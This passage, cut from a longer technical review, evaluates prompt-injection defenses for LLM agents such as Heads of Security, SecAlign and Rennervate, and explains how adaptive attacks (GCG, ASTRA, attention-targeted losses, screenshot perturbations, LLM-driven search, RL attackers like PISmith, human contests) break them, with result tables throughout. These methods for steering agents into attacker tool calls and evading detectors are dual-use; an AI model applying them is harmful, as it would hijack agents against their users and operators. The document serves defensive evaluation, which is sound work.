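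(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

This never exceeds e^B. It is 5.5 with one rule on each side and B = ln 10. In tests on a small trained model, the competing text had to repeat more times before it took over when the bias was larger.

None of this shows how hard it would be to attack a whole model, where the same words have to work on many heads with different gates. But the attacker may not need equal attention, since a head that gives the planted text 9% of its attention still passes on some of that text's information. Shilov and colleagues' white-box attack reached a 50% success rate with roughly three times the computation it needed against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B.

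### A label instead of a detector

The software assigns each label before the model runs, so nothing written in a tool's output can change it. Once the labels are set, the gates are constants. Gradients pass through them as in any ordinary model, so a tester has no yes-or-no decision to work around.

The protection then depends on the labels being right. Chen and colleagues also assume, for SecAlign, that the agent knows how far to trust each input and that planted text cannot escape from its slot in the message format. If a user pastes a web page into a request and the software labels the whole request as trusted, the gates treat a planted instruction on that page like the user's own words. The model's own output is also labeled as trusted, so any planted instruction it repeats in its reasoning gets that label too.

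Labeling text well can take work. For WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses copies of Reddit and GitLab, Shilov and colleagues labeled user-written text, such as posts and issue titles, as untrusted and the fixed parts of the interface as trusted. An operator would have to know each website well enough to do the same.

The way text is labeled can make a defense look more effective than it would be in a real application, as a related defense shows. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, fine-tuned models with four source labels and a single table of attention biases shared by all heads and layers. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.05% of cases on three test sets unlike the training data. However, the training examples apply the untrusted label only to the planted text and treat the document around it as permitted content. A real application would have to label the whole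 document as untrusted, because the start of the planted text would be unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model would then suppress the legitimate content too.

Even perfect source labels don't help when a task requires following outside instructions, such as installing a software package from its documentation. Shilov and colleagues say that strict separation suits only content meant to be read as data, and that another method is needed to determine which outside instructions the user has authorized.

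### Results against fixed attacks

Shilov and colleagues used four agent benchmarks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn put injections written to one fixed template into tool outputs, and WASP puts them into web pages. LLMail-Inject asks the agent to summarize emails that include attacks people wrote for a public contest. None of these attacks adapts to Heads of Security. On Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

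| Benchmark | Measure | No defense | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Utility without attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| | Utility under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| | ASR | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | Utility without attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| | Utility under attack | 30.9% | 38.3% | 18.4% |
| | ASR | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WASP | Utility without attack | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
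| | Utility under attack | 62.4% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| | ASR | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| LLMail-Inject | Utility under attack | 80.2% | 84.6% | 82.4% |
| | ASR | 2.1% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

Heads of Security had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on every benchmark, but SecAlign was close on three of them and let the agent finish more work on two. SecAlign's ASR was high on LLMail-Inject because, as a side effect, it made tool calls in about 30% of its responses when the user had asked only for a summary. Some of those calls used the attacker's address.

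The largest drop in utility was on AgentDyn, where Heads of Security cut the agent's utility by nearly half. Every task in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) depends on at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Gates that reduce attention to outside text could well make the agent miss such instructions, but this can't fully explain the drop, because SecAlign also trains the model to ignore instructions in data, and it raised utility. A tester could check whether missed instructions contribute by labeling only the helpful ones as trusted and running the tasks again. The figures without an attack are rough because the benchmark has only 60 user tasks.

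Shilov and colleagues trained several versions for GPT-OSS-20B with different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the gates. The table gives utility under attack, then ASR, for the lowest and highest learning rates. The SecAlign row uses a learning rate in between.

| Defense | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% / 23.8% | 47.3% / 38.2% | 49.3% / 10.2% | 96.1% / 2.9% |
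| SecAlign | 56.6% / 2.2% | 53.6% / 13.6% | 55.0% / 5.7% | 99.6% / 0.1% |
| ASIDE | 10.4% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% |
| Heads of Security, lowest rate | 64.6% / 3.4% | 50.2% / 8.9% | 69.1% / 1.2% | 99.0% / 0.05% |
| Heads of Security, highest rate | 59.6% / 1.1% | 38.8% / 0.9% | 54.1% / 0.2% | 89.0% / 0.0% |

The lowest rate preserved utility on all four benchmarks but left 8.9% of AgentDyn attacks successful. The highest rate reduced that to 0.9%, but the agent then completed 41.7% of AgentDyn tasks when not under attack, compared with 58.3% for the undefended model. The headline result for GPT-OSS-20B uses the highest rate, so its robustness comes with this loss of utility.

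ASIDE's perfect ASR shows why the table should include utility. *ASIDE* (2025) marks data by rotating the vectors of its tokens by 90 degrees before the first layer. On GPT-OSS-20B, it left the model unable to use tools properly. In 79 of 95 AgentDojo tasks without an attack, the agent got no tool output at all. ASIDE's developers had limited their work to single exchanges, so this test falls outside its intended use. Three of those developers also worked on *Heads of Security*, whose team tried several ways of adapting ASIDE, so a careless comparison is less likely.

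### Ordinary tasks and conversations

SecAlign did badly on some tests that involve no attack. When five solved examples preceded a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.3% without a defense, 54.8% with Heads of Security and 16.1% with SecAlign. With SecAlign, the model often answered one of the examples instead of the question. Its score with SecAlign rose to 54.0% when each example had its own turn in the conversation, the format Chen and colleagues had used.

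The comparison is less impressive for Heads of Security than it looks because Shilov and colleagues labeled all of the exam text as trusted, and the gates can hardly affect an input with no untrusted text. A test with three-turn conversations is more informative because one turn included untrusted data. Heads of Security stayed close to the undefended model, which completed 97% to 100% of the instructions. When the untrusted data appeared in the second turn, SecAlign completed only 43% of that turn's instructions.

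### Why the heads have separate gates

A simpler defense is to reduce attention to untrusted text equally in all heads. Shilov and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B at several strengths. With attention cut about tenfold, the agent completed 31.6% of AgentDyn tasks under attack, at an ASR of 5.0%. One trained version of Heads of Security did better on both measures, with 45.9% of tasks completed and an ASR of 3.9%. With attention cut about 28-fold, attacks almost never succeeded, but the agent completed only 2.7% of its tasks.

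PASTA also worked worse when it steered every head, though InstABoost works well without selecting heads. The difference may arise because an agent has to extract dates, prices and account numbers from the same text whose influence the defense reduces. The experiment also changed more than one thing, because the uniform cut was untrained and stayed the same whichever channel was attending to the text. A trained table shared by all heads would be a fairer comparison. *Origin Is All You Need* describes a model with such a table but does not test it on agent tasks.

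Most of the trained gates shift attention away from untrusted text, and a minority shift attention toward it. To find out what the minority do, Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarize emails and flag any injected instructions, with only some of the gates switched on:

| Gates switched on | Emails sent for the attacker | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
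| Those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The heads that read more untrusted text appear to help the model notice injections. With all the gates on, the defended model flagged fewer than a third as many injections as the original. Its user would therefore get less warning of attacks, which an evaluation would miss if it counted only completed tasks and successful attacks. The first column is less informative, because the undefended model rarely sent the email anyway.

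## Testing with full access to the model

All the attacks on Heads of Security described so far had fixed wording. A white-box tester has the weights, gates and source labels, and can search for wording that gets past the defense. When Shilov and colleagues ran such a search, it succeeded far more often than the fixed attacks had. To judge that result, and the weaker tests of some other defenses, readers need to know how these searches work and how they can fail.

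### How to run the test

The usual white-box attack on a language model adds a string of tokens s to a planted instruction. It then adjusts s to make the model more likely to write a chosen output y, such as a tool call that pays the attacker. With x for everything else the model reads, the search tries to reduce

L(s) = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The loss L falls as the tool call becomes more probable. A good test has six steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the defense look stronger than it is.

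1. Break the undefended model first, with the same cases and the same budget. If the attack rarely works even there, its failure against the defended model is weak evidence of robustness. Readers can only check this if the tester reports the success rate on the undefended model.

2. Run the attack through the defense exactly as an operator would deploy it, with the same gates, labels, chat format and tool definitions. Testers sometimes attack the plain model and reuse the results. A less obvious problem is that the search works with tokens while the agent receives text. The search might pick the tokens "in" and "form", which the model reads back as the single token "inform". The symptom is an attack that works during the search and fails in the running agent.

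3. Replace any gradient the defense blocks. This applies to the yes-or-no triggers in ICON and ARGUS, and to the step in which ICON picks the most-attended tokens. As with image classifiers, the stand-in should leave the forward run exact. If random changes work as well as the gradient does, the stand-in may be poor.

4. Include any detector in the objective. The search then reduces L(s) + λ · D(s), where D is the detector's continuous score and λ sets how much evasion counts. If λ is too small, the detector catches everything. If it is too large, the text looks harmless and has no effect on the agent. Testers should try several values, and should be suspicious if an attack that takes account of the detector does no better than one that ignores it.

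5. Vary the method, including the objective, the starting text, the length and the search algorithm. At least one attack should work without gradients, because several gradient attacks can fail for the same reason, as they did against k-Winners-Take-All. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the budget was too small.

6. Confirm each success by running the agent and checking what it did. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the whole tool call, or that the call will execute. The sign of trouble is a loss that keeps falling while the agent's behavior stays the same.

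### Why a failed attack on text proves less

In the CIFAR-10 example, following the gradient raised the loss about fifty times as much as random changes of the same size did. The gradient is much less useful for text attacks because it predicts the effect of a tiny change, and replacing one token with another is a large one. The best-known text attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It tries a few hundred of them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats.

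In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) measured how much the shortlist helps. They ran GCG on 50 examples for 500 rounds, with 512 candidates per round, then repeated the search with randomly chosen candidates. Averaged over several runs, the two versions did about equally well. Single runs often differed a lot because of the random starting text. The result of running a text attack only once per case may therefore depend on a lucky or unlucky start, and Pandya and colleagues recommend random starts instead of a fixed one.

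The search also covers very little of the space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁵ possible strings of 25 tokens, and a run like the one above tries 256,000 of them. A great many working strings could exist even if the search finds none.

Text also lacks a natural bound like ε, since an attacker who controls a web page can add another paragraph without anyone noticing. Testers therefore have to choose any limit on the number of added tokens themselves. Pandya and colleagues propose reporting attack success over a range of lengths instead of at one. They suggest that under a strong defense, success should increase only slightly as the attacker is allowed more tokens.

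Without a bound, testers lose a useful check. An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is broken. For Heads of Security, testers could use a rough substitute by labeling the planted text as trusted. The attack should then do about as well as it does on the undefended model. If it doesn't, the test is probably faulty.

### An attack aimed at attention

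GCG tries to make the attacker's output more probable and ignores how the model arrives at it. Pandya and colleagues developed an attack called ASTRA that first tries to move the model's attention onto the planted instruction. They reasoned that a model would follow the instruction readily if it were the only text in the input. ASTRA therefore looks for added tokens that reduce

attention loss = Σₕ wₕ · (1 − aₕ)

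Here aₕ is the share of head h's attention that goes to the planted instruction, and wₕ is the head's weight. ASTRA computes the weights from gradients, giving a head more weight if small changes in its attention would strongly affect the probability of the attacker's output. It leaves out the 75% of heads with the least effect. It runs 350 rounds of reducing the attention loss, then 150 rounds of ordinary GCG.

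The targets were SecAlign and StruQ, an earlier defense that fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions inside special delimiters. The SecAlign paper had reported almost no successful GCG attacks. The results below are for SecAlign, and GCG ran for 500 rounds, the same as ASTRA.

| Added tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
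| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 70% as the highest success rate, but the results reach 82.5%. Against Llama-3-8B, going from 20 tokens to 25 nearly tripled ASTRA's success rate, so a test at 20 tokens alone would have greatly understated it. StruQ was weaker. With 20 tokens, GCG broke 28 of 40 examples on Mistral-7B and 23 of 40 on Llama-3-8B. ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining 12 and 8 of the remaining 17.

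These tests used only 40 examples because hardware limits ruled out another ten, so each example accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The attacker knew the user's entire prompt and only had to make the model begin its answer with one particular word, a goal taken from the original evaluations. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) criticizes those evaluations for relying mainly on a single injected prompt, and its own GCG results differed markedly from those reported by the defenses' developers. There is good evidence that SecAlign and StruQ are weaker than first reported, but the exact rates may not carry over to agents that call tools.

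ASTRA's success shows that attention can be a more productive target than the output, but it doesn't show that attention gates would fail, because fine-tuning leaves the attention calculation in place. A tester of Heads of Security could apply this by giving more weight to heads whose gates still let untrusted text through. The attack's main drawback is memory use, because it has to store every attention weight. It also ran at about half the speed of GCG on the team's hardware.

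### Fifty rounds against Heads of Security

Heads of Security reports the most thorough white-box test that developers of an internal-modulation defense have yet published. Shilov and colleagues started with the strongest attack from *Claudini*, the project in which AI agents developed attacks on language models. They then had an AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, improve the attack against GPT-OSS-20B with the gates switched on.

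Over 50 rounds, GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote the attack's code and tried each version on six AgentDojo cases. It could read the weights, gates, gradients and the results of earlier rounds, but it could not change the cases, the defended model, the length of the added text (120 tokens), the compute budget or the success check. Without these restrictions, an AI attacker might raise its score by making the test easier.

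The team ranked the versions by how many of the six tool calls the agent executed. The version with the lowest loss, 0.245, used a stand-in for the gates' gradient, and the agent executed none of the calls. The version they selected had a higher loss, 0.344, but the agent executed three of the calls.

An attack with a lower loss can succeed less often because the loss is an average over tokens. Suppose a tool call has 30 tokens. If the model is almost certain of 29 of them but gives the other a probability of 0.1%, the average loss is only 0.23, but the model will write a different token there and the call will fail. If every token has a probability of 71%, the average loss is higher, at 0.34, but each token is the model's first choice and the call succeeds. A tester who picked the attack by its loss would have reported that Heads of Security withstood it.

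The selected attack was then tested on 100 other AgentDojo cases, which had not been shown to GPT-5.6-Sol, and 100 cases from InjecAgent. The attack searched for a separate text for each case, using up to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A case counts as broken if any text found within this limit made the agent carry out the attacker's goal.

| | Undefended GPT-OSS-20B | With Heads of Security |
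|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original attack | 55% | 48% |
| AgentDojo, improved attack | 82–83% | At least 50% |
| InjecAgent, original attack | 31% | 2% |
| InjecAgent, improved attack | 95% | 90% |
| Compute to reach 50% on AgentDojo | About 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | About 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |
| Compute to reach 50% on InjecAgent | About 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs |

On AgentDojo, the improved attack exceeded a 50% success rate against Heads of Security with about 40% of its budget left. On InjecAgent, the original attack succeeded 2% of the time, which would have made the gates seem to stop almost every attack by someone with the model's weights. But it succeeded only 31% of the time on the undefended model, a sign that the attack itself was weak.

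As success against the gated model jumped from 2% to 90%, success against the undefended model also rose, from 31% to 95%. Much of the gain therefore came from a better attack in general, and the jump doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Sol found a special way around the gates. The selected version discards text that changes when the model reads it back, keeps a small store of its best candidates and refines them one token at a time. None of this is specific to attention gates. A tester could separate the general improvement from any gate-specific one by spending another 50 rounds improving the attack against the undefended model and comparing the results.

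That comparison would probably make the gates look somewhat better. Attacking Heads of Security already took about three times as much compute as attacking the undefended model, even though the attack had been developed against Heads of Security alone. The choice of AgentDojo cases may also have hidden some of the gates' benefit. Shilov and colleagues kept only cases in which a fixed attack had failed against all the versions they compared, which removed many of the cases where the undefended model was easiest to attack.

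However, 50 rounds on six cases is a small search, and a single case shifts the result by 17 percentage points. None of the 13 versions after the selected one broke a fourth case, but this may only mean that GPT-5.6-Sol had stopped producing new approaches. The selected attack's objective also had no term for attention, so an objective like ASTRA's might reduce the threefold difference.

SecAlign did worse than the gates in this test. The improved attack broke SecAlign in all 100 InjecAgent cases and needed about as much compute as it did against the undefended model. On AgentDojo, the original attack succeeded in 71% of cases against SecAlign and 55% against the undefended model, while the improved attack succeeded in 82% to 83% against both. Testing with a weak attack can therefore rank two models incorrectly as well as underestimate the attack success rates.

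How the tester counts successes has a smaller effect. The attack on Heads of Security succeeded 90% of the time on InjecAgent, but would have succeeded 84% of the time if the attacker had used only the search's final text. The 90% figure seems right for an attacker with a full copy of the agent, who can try every candidate text offline before planting one.

There is much less evidence on Llama-3.3-70B. Each run of that model costs more than twenty times as much as a run of GPT-OSS-20B, so even after raising the budget fiftyfold, the team could afford only 20 AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded in 12 cases without a defense, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with Heads of Security. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 20 is about 15% to 59%. Both defenses seem to help, but 20 cases are too few to show which is better.

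Overall, the gates made the attack harder but didn't prevent it, as one would expect if each gate hinders the attacker only by a limited amount. The defense did much better against fixed attacks, where the ASR was about 1%.

### Rennervate's test against an attacker who knows the detector

Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, use attention to find planted text and delete it. Their system, Rennervate, appeared at NDSS 2026, a leading security conference. It works in four steps:

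1. The model starts its answer, and Rennervate records how much attention each of the first 32 output tokens pays to every token of the outside text, in every head and layer.
2. A small neural network combines these numbers, first across the output tokens and then across the heads, and scores each token as planted or clean.
3. Rennervate averages the scores over five neighboring tokens, so that isolated mistakes matter less. A run of more than five flagged tokens counts as an attack.
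4. It deletes the flagged tokens, and the model works from what remains.

Rennervate relies on the same kind of signal as ICON, but it edits the text, so it falls outside the definition of an internal-modulation defense. Its developers, unlike ICON's, tested their defense against an attacker with access to the gradients of both the model and the detector.

Almost no fixed attacks succeeded against Rennervate. On five models, the attacks succeeded in 60.8% to 85.9% of cases without a defense and in at most 0.2% with it. Deleting text sometimes damaged the user's task. When the task was to correct grammar and the planted text contained a different exercise, a judge compared answers based on the cleaned text with answers based on the original. The judge preferred the answers based on the cleaned text in only 2% to 17% of comparisons, whereas 50% would have meant no loss.

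For the white-box test, Zhong and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards text for making the detector label every token as clean. They ran this attack for 500 rounds on LLaMA2-7B. They had also tested ordinary GCG, which ignores the detector, on the same five datasets, although they did not compare the two sets of results:

| Dataset | Ordinary GCG against Rennervate | GCG with the evasion term |
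|---|---|---|
| FIPI, the team's own dataset | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| MRPC (matching sentences) | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Jfleg (grammar) | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RTE (inference) | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Average | 2.2% | 2.4% |

Without Rennervate, both attacks succeeded in at least 93% of cases on every dataset. With it, knowing about the detector barely helped the attacker, and on the grammar dataset the informed attack did worse than the uninformed one. This is more likely because the evasion term didn't work than because Rennervate is so robust that the extra knowledge is useless. GCG already has trouble optimizing for one objective, and here it had to optimize for two.

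The evasion term was also stricter than necessary, because it was set up to favor a clean label on every token in the input. An attacker only has to get enough of the instruction past the deletion step for the model to act on it. A better test would use several weights for the term and report how far the detector's scores moved. It would also run longer and include a method other than GCG.

Another weakness of the white-box test is that it covered only LLaMA2-7B and left out LLaMA3-8B, the model on which Rennervate had already performed worst. In separate tests, attackers who could only send queries had a 0% success rate against LLaMA2-7B with Rennervate. On LLaMA3-8B, one of those attackers succeeded in 19% of cases, using at most 20 queries for each.

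For these reasons, the white-box test was not strong. It shows that Rennervate resists one straightforward gradient attack on text tasks without tool calls. Attackers have evaded detectors that read a model's hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer), so there is no general reason to expect detectors inside the model to resist attack.

### Screenshots make gradients useful again

When an agent reads screenshots, an attacker avoids most of the obstacles to searching text, because pixel values can change by small amounts. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two models that find where to click on a screen. These models write the click position as digits, such as 950 for a horizontal position on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In one example, changes of at most 16/255 per color value moved a click from a quantity field to the checkout button.

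The choice of objective made a large difference. An error in the hundreds digit moves the click a hundred times as far as the same error in the ones digit, but the usual loss treats all digits alike. Ran and Zhao gave the leading digits more weight:

| Model | Clicks moved to the attacker's target, best earlier objective | With weighted digits |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 13.1% | 44.9% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 15.6% | 62.7% |

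A tester who tried only the earlier objectives would have underestimated the danger by a factor of three or four, even with complete access and working gradients. Ran and Zhao counted an attack as successful only if the click landed inside the target, so these figures measure the model's action instead of the loss. They also report success rates of 75.1% and 72.9% for merely making the model miss the right button, but those include answers that contain no usable position.

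The attack assumes that the attacker can alter the whole screenshot, but an outsider can usually change only part of a page. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes a demonstration under that restriction, with an agent running on UI-TARS-7B-DPO. The user wanted the first recommended playlist on a website, and the attacker controlled a single image among the recommendations. The agent opened the playlist when the image was the original, but went to a promotional site when the image was slightly altered. One example is little evidence of how often such an attack would work, but it shows that altering part of a page can be enough.

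Neither test included a defense that changes attention or layers. LaSM would be easy to add, because one of the models it protects is closely related to OS-Atlas-Base-7B.

Tests of screen agents also have to include any processing applied to an image before the model sees it. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, made images that caused Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, to answer harmful requests in 92% of cases. Success fell to 10% when they shrank the images to 90% of their size and enlarged them again, and to 6% when they applied JPEG compression. However, they had not optimized the images to survive these changes. Attackers can usually account for such steps when optimizing images, as others have done for JPEG compression in attacks on image classifiers, so these drops are not good evidence of protection.

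### Boosting attention to the system prompt

The attack by Li and colleagues draws attention away from the system prompt, where a developer puts the model's rules. It adds to the usual loss a penalty for attention to the system prompt and the markers around it, and a reward for attention to the image. On LLaVA-1.5, another model that reads images, the attack cut the share of attention on the system prompt and markers from 34% to 6%. On Qwen-VL, it succeeded in up to 94.4% of cases, compared with 68.8% for an attack that used only the output.

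The natural response is to push the attention back. Li and colleagues tried adding a constant b to the attention scores of the system prompt's tokens, much as InstABoost does for instructions. They tested three values of b on Qwen-VL, with one adversarial image and 50 harmful requests:

| b | Multiplies the exponentiated score by | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no boost) | 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 76% |
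| 1.0 | 2.7 | 84% |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 26% |

They take the weaker protection at 1.0 than at 0.5 as a sign that a moderate boost leaves the model better able to use its context. The difference could as easily be chance, because it amounts to only four requests and the model's answers were partly random. The drop to 26% is too large to be chance. But the strongest boost also shortened the model's answers, so some of the apparent protection may come from a general loss of ability. Testing harmless requests at the same setting would help show how much.

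A monitor based on the same idea flagged inputs for which the model paid little attention to the system prompt compared with the image. It missed many successful attacks because this ratio stayed within the normal range.

Li and colleagues set out to test these defenses against adaptive attackers, but they don't describe optimizing the image again with the boost on. The 26% is therefore the success rate of an attack designed for the unboosted model. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't block gradients, so an attacker could rerun the same search on the boosted model. Success would probably rise above 26%, but how far depends on whether small pixel changes can overcome a sevenfold boost.

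## Testing by queries and by transfer

Most attackers can't compute a gradient because they don't have the model's weights. Someone who posts a hotel review to trick an agent into sending money may learn only whether the payment arrived. Attacks that only send text and observe the result therefore reflect what many real attackers can do. They also help check white-box results, because a blocked gradient or a poor stand-in for it can't stop an attack that never uses gradients.

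The tests of Heads of Security include a case where this check would have helped. The original white-box attack on the gates succeeded in 2% of InjecAgent cases, while a black-box attack that Shilov and colleagues ran on the same 100 goals reached 10%. Image work treats a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign, although this black-box attack could also write longer text. The black-box figure alone would have been misleading too, since the improved white-box attack reached 90%.

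### Search by a language model

In the simplest black-box attack, a language model reads earlier attempts and their results, writes a new injection, and tests it on the agent. Nasr and colleagues ran such a search, keeping a varied store of past attempts and having a model write eight new candidates at a time. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the agent's responses. They added the rating because success or failure alone doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which would leave the search close to random guessing.

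Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found a way to search with success or failure alone. They try each injection on several user requests that all lead the agent to the same planted text, then count the successes:

score(x) = number of requests for which the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading x

An injection that works for three requests out of ten ranks above one that works for a single request, so the search can build on partial progress. This ranking also suits a realistic attacker, who plants one text without knowing what users will ask. The model running the search receives the five best injections so far, analyzes why they worked or failed, and writes another. The search stops after six rounds.

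Some testers give the attacker more feedback. In *AdapTools*, after a failed attack, Wang and colleagues have a language model read the agent's reasoning to find out why the agent refused. Few outsiders could see that reasoning, but developers testing their own agent can, and using it makes the test harder.

Six rounds were enough to raise attack success against several defenses. On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every static attack in AutoDojo but let 28.0% of the searched attacks succeed. Attack success against DataFilter, which removes suspected injections from tool outputs, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's tool calls, it rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%.

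Attackers with more queries and more feedback can do more damage. Nasr and colleagues gave their search up to 800 queries per case and access to the filter's confidence score. It succeeded against PIGuard in 71% of cases on Gemini-2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. The models and tasks differ from those in AutoDojo, so the comparison is rough, but a six-round search is clearly a minimum test.

It is hard to know when to stop searching, because a run of failed attacks is weak evidence that the next hundred will fail too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) attacked chatbots that had secrets in their prompts, with ten attempts per round. The defenses that eventually failed leaked almost nothing for many rounds, then nearly everything in a single round. The first failed at round 39 and the last at round 277, so a tester who stopped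 after 25 rounds would have seen only partial leaks. Most of the team works for a company that sells this kind of testing, and a chatbot leaking a secret is not an agent making a tool call, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

### Reinforcement learning

Instead of searching separately for each case, a tester can train a model to write injections. In reinforcement learning (RL), the attacker model writes a group of candidates for each goal, the defended agent reads them, and each success earns a reward. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares every candidate with its group:

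Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is candidate i's reward (1 for success, 0 for failure), r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes candidates with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every candidate fails, every reward equals the average, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. A strong defense can therefore prevent the training from making any progress. RL-Hammer, a method from 2025, adds an easier second target so that some attempts earn a reward from the start.

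Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, studied what goes wrong in training an attacker model when its attacks rarely succeed. The model fixes on the few phrasings that worked, its outputs become increasingly alike, and it stops finding new phrasings. Even when it keeps exploring, the many failures outweigh the few successes in each update. The researchers therefore rewarded variety when outputs became too uniform, and gave successful attacks extra weight when successes were scarce.

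They tested each change against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, averaging the success of single attempts over 13 text benchmarks:

| Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| GRPO with extra weight on successes | 9% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| GRPO with the variety reward | 57% |
| PISmith (both changes) | 87% |

All of these attackers started from the same model and trained on the same 100 examples. A developer who ran only standard GRPO would have reported 5% and could honestly have called the attack adaptive.

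More varied training examples also helped PISmith. Its single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52% when Yin and colleagues added coding tasks from AgentDyn to the training set.

Whether search or RL works better depends on the query budget. Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo and four earlier attacks, including RL-Hammer and PISmith, the same small number of queries to GPT-4o-mini. Without a defense, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases and the best of the others in 23.1%. But with its normal training, PISmith reached 62% on the same model in Yin and colleagues' AgentDojo test, which used a different selection of tasks. A tester with a small query budget should probably use search, and one with a large budget should use both.

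### What human attackers add

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. People did better partly because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search.

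Contests are a good way to find attacks, but they don't measure well how much a defense helps. In one task with Gemini-2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% succeeded with the Spotlighting defense. Spotlighting probably didn't make the agent that much easier to attack. The contestants who attacked the two versions may have differed in skill and effort, and the organizers hadn't told them which version had a defense.

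*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another large public contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide the attack from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

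A low success rate per attempt can make a model seem safer than it is. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

### Twelve defenses against stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* mainly re-tests published defenses with attacks that adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve, covering both prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get harmful output). For each defense, they used whichever of these methods they thought most likely to work: gradient attacks, RL, search and human attackers.

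| How the defense works | Defenses | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds text to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Retrains the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
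| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the searching model was given no information about MELON, and in 95% when it was given a full description but still had no access to weights or gradients.

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Behind the summary figures, as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for the search, the results depend heavily on the model:

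| Model | Defense | Static attack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 35% | 100% |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | None | 5% | 96% |
| | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
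| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |

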